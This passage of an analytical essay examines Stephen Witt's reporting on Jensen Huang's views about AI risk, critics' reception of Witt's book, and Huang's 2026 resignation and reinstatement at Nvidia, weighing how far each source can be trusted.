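Witt went on doing this after the essay. The notes for *Is AI Too Big to Fail or Too Dangerous to Succeed?* (2025), a podcast episode from November 1, mention his "dire warning" but describe the episode as more hopeful than listeners would expect. In December he talked to Lichtenberg at Fortune, a business magazine, about robots, visas and whether AI stocks were a bubble. Witt compared Huang to Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's fixer. The published interview doesn't mention pathogens or the end of the world, though Witt had warned of both in the Times two months earlier. Lichtenberg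 may not have asked about them, or may have cut that part.

There is a better case that his unease hardened. In April 2025 he mostly talked about people having nothing to do, and by the fall he was talking about people dying. The essay also described a mechanism for the harm, while the book's ending had only conveyed a mood. But he had heard about the pathogen from Bengio before the book came out, and the end of consciousness is hardly milder than the end of the world. He gave no odds in his interviews with Remnick, TechStuff or EconTalk, and he was most undecided in the latest, EconTalk, which would be odd if he had been growing steadily more frightened.

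So Witt mainly spoke more openly in the essay, though he also somewhat changed which danger he put first. He did not turn against the technology. In a New Yorker article on data centers that fall, he wrote that Nvidia has to succeed if Americans want to retire comfortably, because so much of their savings is in its stock. When the host of TechStuff tried to wrap up after the remark about a big accident, Witt added that his own experience of AI had been mostly good, and that if people could bring it under control, they might be entering "an age of prosperity and wonder".

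## How did readers and critics respond, and how far can the portrait be trusted?

Reviewers of *The Thinking Machine* rarely disputed Witt's account of what Huang told him about AI, but they disagreed about whether Huang was right and, later, about whether he was honest.

John Hawkins, whose review on Stuff first ran in The Conversation, was inclined to agree with Huang that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity. But Huang had treated the low odds as a reason to stop discussing the question with Witt, and Hawkins thought it deserved more consideration than that. He didn't say how unlikely he thought extinction was, or what more consideration would involve. Still, his position makes sense, since most people buy a smoke alarm even though they don't expect their house to burn down.

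Hawkins also described Huang's irritation when a journalist wondered whether he was the Robert Oppenheimer of AI. Huang answered that he wasn't building bombs. That is true, but it doesn't address the point of the comparison, which is how far people are responsible for what others do with their work.

The reviewer who guessed that Huang reasons from what is good for his business shared Witt's alarm. The reviewer expected Huang to give alignment more thought than usual if worries about it began to hurt Nvidia politically, but couldn't tell whether he would then try to solve the problem or to convince the world not to worry. Huang did some of both in September 2026, when AI break-ins were in the news. Nvidia launched its safety platform, and he told CBS there was no chance of the world ending in 2030. The guess about his reasoning has held up fairly well, though he might have done the same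 if he sincerely saw AI safety as ordinary engineering.

Russ Roberts had a milder suspicion. He said on EconTalk that Huang had made more than $100 billion by embracing AI, which must affect what he is able to believe about it. On this view, Huang sincerely believes what he says.

Witt has reported one fact that fits the business theory badly. In April 2026 he gave an interview to the technology journalist David Pogue for a television story that never aired. In the version published that November, *Jensen Huang is a Family Man* (Pogue, 2026), Witt said that almost everyone in Silicon Valley except Huang opposed a proposed California tax on billionaires. Huang, not Nvidia, would have paid the tax, so this is only a partial test. But he evidently doesn't derive every opinion from his own interests.

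### The reply to the essay

Witt's essay in the Times reached people who hadn't read the book. The Fox News columnist who picked out Yoshua Bengio's sleepless nights paired the essay with a Washington Post article by Eric Oliver, a University of Chicago professor. Oliver had written that some industry leaders put the chance of an AI cataclysm at 25 percent, and that nobody knew what data the figure was based on. The columnist dropped this caveat within a sentence, joking that there was a 1 in 4 chance of extinction.

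In passing, the columnist made Huang's argument that society adapted after cars ruined the buggy trade, but ended by comparing AI to Frankenstein's monster. The columnist also found it strange that AI's creators hadn't built in safety measures, or couldn't. AI companies have built some in, and Witt's essay was partly about why those measures might not be enough. The columnist reacted to the essay's mood and didn't test any step of its argument.

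### Whose side is Huang on?

Other readers were more concerned with Huang's loyalties than with extinction. The Claremont Review of Books, a conservative American quarterly, reviewed Witt's book alongside *The Nvidia Way*, a biography of Huang by the financial journalist Tae Kim. The reviewer thought Witt understood Huang's character better than Kim did, and quoted the outburst that ends Witt's book. "This cannot be a ridiculous sci-fi story," Huang told Witt, and then insisted that he was a serious person doing serious work.

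The reviewer took this as a sign of how single-minded inventors are, and thought the same drive might pull Huang away from his country, citing China as the example. Huang says that half of the world's AI researchers work there and that keeping American chips out only strengthens Chinese chipmakers. The reviewer wasn't persuaded, and criticized as "unwise" a 2025 deal that gives the US government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold to China. This worry is about who will own powerful AI, so a person could share it and still agree with Huang that the machines themselves are harmless.

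In *Jensen Huang, from hero to zero*, the British technology journalist Cellan-Jones (2026) describes losing his trust in Huang halfway down a page of Witt's book. He was enjoying the book and was delighted to read that in forty years Huang had "never offered a single political opinion about anything", since he thought he had found a technology billionaire who kept out of politics. Then he saw a footnote, added after the first edition, in which Witt reported that Huang had become close to President Trump, that Nvidia was helping to pay for Trump's new White House ballroom, and that Huang had praised Trump's charm and genius on Joe Rogan's podcast.

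Cellan-Jones concluded that Huang was either stupid or dishonest, and he didn't think Huang was stupid. He also distrusted Huang on AI, because he thought Huang and other executives were asking the public to accept light regulation on faith.

Huang may, however, have meant his praise of Trump. Witt told Pogue that Huang seems to like Trump personally, though on EconTalk in March Witt had described the friendship as an engineering problem. Huang's praise for a president who decides where Nvidia may sell its chips is also weak evidence of what he thinks about neural networks. But Cellan-Jones had reason to be warier of Huang, because if Huang will flatter a politician to sell chips, he might also play down a danger to sell them.

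### How well the book holds up

The footnote was also a correction. Witt said on EconTalk that Huang's friendship with Trump had proved the book wrong about Huang's politics, but the claim was probably already wrong when Witt wrote it. The reviewer who shared Witt's alarm had looked for political opinions from Huang and found some, on immigration and export restrictions.

Witt's readers also concluded that Huang rarely fires anyone. Hawkins called firing a last resort, and Cellan-Jones took the difficulty of getting sacked as a sign of kindness. In Kim's biography, as the Claremont reviewer summarized it, Huang isn't shy about firing people, and employees who don't rise get pushed out. Both accounts could be true if Huang spares the people he shouts at while his managers remove others, but each book on its own leaves a different impression of him.

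At least one of the book's figures is far off. Hawkins repeated Witt's statement that a student who has ChatGPT write an essay uses as much electricity as running a microwave for an hour, or roughly 1,000 watt-hours. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its own chatbot took about a quarter of a watt-hour. An essay takes more work than a typical request, but not thousands of times more.

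Witt can also oversell Huang. He told both EconTalk and Pogue that Huang is like a prophet, except that his predictions come true. But by Witt's own account, Nvidia ranked computer vision, the use that led to the AI boom, near the bottom of its list. If Huang's predictions were as reliable as Witt says, his prediction that AI will turn out fine should reassure everyone, including Witt.

The interviews about AI have none of these problems, but the way Huang talks creates another. Witt said on EconTalk that Huang rewrites the past to suit the story he wants to tell, and that Huang's own executives say his advice can contradict itself within a sentence. Witt told Pogue that a friend of Huang's had explained the contradictions to him. According to the friend, Huang thinks aloud and says new ideas as they occur to him, even in an interview, rather than trying to stay on message like a politician.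 Witt added that Huang doesn't try to hide his real self from the media, and called this his favorite thing about Huang.

A reader should check Huang's stories about the past against other people's, and shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact words of any one interview. That applies to the "0% chance" he gave CBS and to his 2023 rule about a human in the loop, which he seems to have dropped. But over three years of thinking aloud, he gave the same general view to Witt in interview after interview, then to Rogan, Axios, CBS and Ezra Klein, so he probably believes it.

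### Eleven days in November

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026. The press had reported that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and there were allegations that a reported $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. Witt was in Singapore the next day to speak at a writers' festival. According to *Jensen Huang biographer Stephen Witt on Nvidia founder's 'cult of personality'* (Hoo, 2026), he had spent years imagining how the Nvidia story might end, including in an AI apocalypse, but said he "did not think it would end like this".

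Speaking about Huang's private life, not AI, Witt said Huang had "certainly fooled me" and had also fooled his executives and his board. He thought the people around Huang had kept silent about it because they were making so much money alongside him that they had no incentive to tell the truth.

He also told Hoo that Huang must have known about the alleged smuggling. Witt inferred this from how well informed Huang is, and offered no document or witness. The allegation is unproved, and a committee of Nvidia's independent directors is still investigating. Trump said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026), but Trump is a friend of Huang's and had been calling for his return. Lawmakers have since questioned Huang for nearly twelve hours, partly about the smuggling claims, according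 to WBAA's *Jensen Huang's biographer weighs in on the Nvidia CEO's House testimony* (2026).

Witt expected Nvidia to choose its next leader from outside the company, because he thought Huang had tainted everyone close to him. He doubted that even Huang's most loyal lieutenants would stand by their boss. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back as chief executive. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior officials, were confident he posed no national security risk.

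Technology founders had campaigned for Huang's return. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post by the investor Paul Graham, who wrote that he had never known the tech world to be more unanimous about anything. Many others shared Witt's mistake, and the board's own chair had told investors only days before that it didn't intend to reinstate Huang. But Witt had studied Huang for three years and his forecast still proved wrong after ten days, so he is more reliable on what Huang has said than on what will happen to him.

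The scandal also changed how people read Witt. Berman (2026), in *The Indispensable Man*, wrote that he had rarely seen a biographer begin with an open mind and "conclude with such repugnance". Berman was reacting to an opinion piece Witt published in the Times on the day of the resignation, and he hadn't yet read the book, which is much warmer. Hawkins thought Witt seemed to admire Huang, and found the Huang portrayed in the book about as grounded as anyone that rich could be. Hoo, writing the day after the resignation, described the Huang in the same book as an egomaniac afraid of losing.

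### What this changes about Huang's views on AI

Witt's possible bias makes very little difference to what we know of Huang's views on AI risk. Witt's evidence dates from years when he liked Huang, though his own fears about AI might have tempted him to make Huang sound more dismissive than he was. But Huang has since publicly called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", which is at least as blunt as anything Witt attributed to him. Readers who distrust Witt can still learn what Huang says about AI from Huang's own interviews.

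It is now harder to tell whether Huang means his dismissal of AI risk. Witt told the Singapore audience that Huang likes to create personas, for himself as much as for others, and that he had played the loyal minister to Trump when he needed to get chips into China. If so, the untroubled engineer could be another persona, and Witt was too trusting when he told Pogue that Huang hides nothing from the media. But a theory of personas can explain any behavior, so it isn't much use as evidence. The strength of Huang's arguments about containment and testing also doesn't depend on what he privately thinks.

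Witt's remarks about money and silence weaken one small part of his reporting. Nvidia employees who kept quiet about Huang to protect their fortunes would have the same reason to speak well of AI, and Witt told Pogue he had read that half of Nvidia's employees are worth more than $25 million. So the beautiful speeches Nvidia people gave him about the future aren't much evidence that it is safe. The problem affects his alarm less, because much of it came from people outside the company, such as Bengio.

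The allegations matter most for Huang's promises. He said in the Klein interview that Nvidia's computing power would never go to AI systems that people had no part in evaluating. If smugglers did move billions of dollars' worth of chips into China, Nvidia lost track of them, whether or not Huang knew, and it can't guarantee anything about the systems that run on them. When the company reinstated him, it said it had set up a committee of directors to oversee export controls and was looking for a chief compliance officer, a job that did not exist when Huang made the promise.
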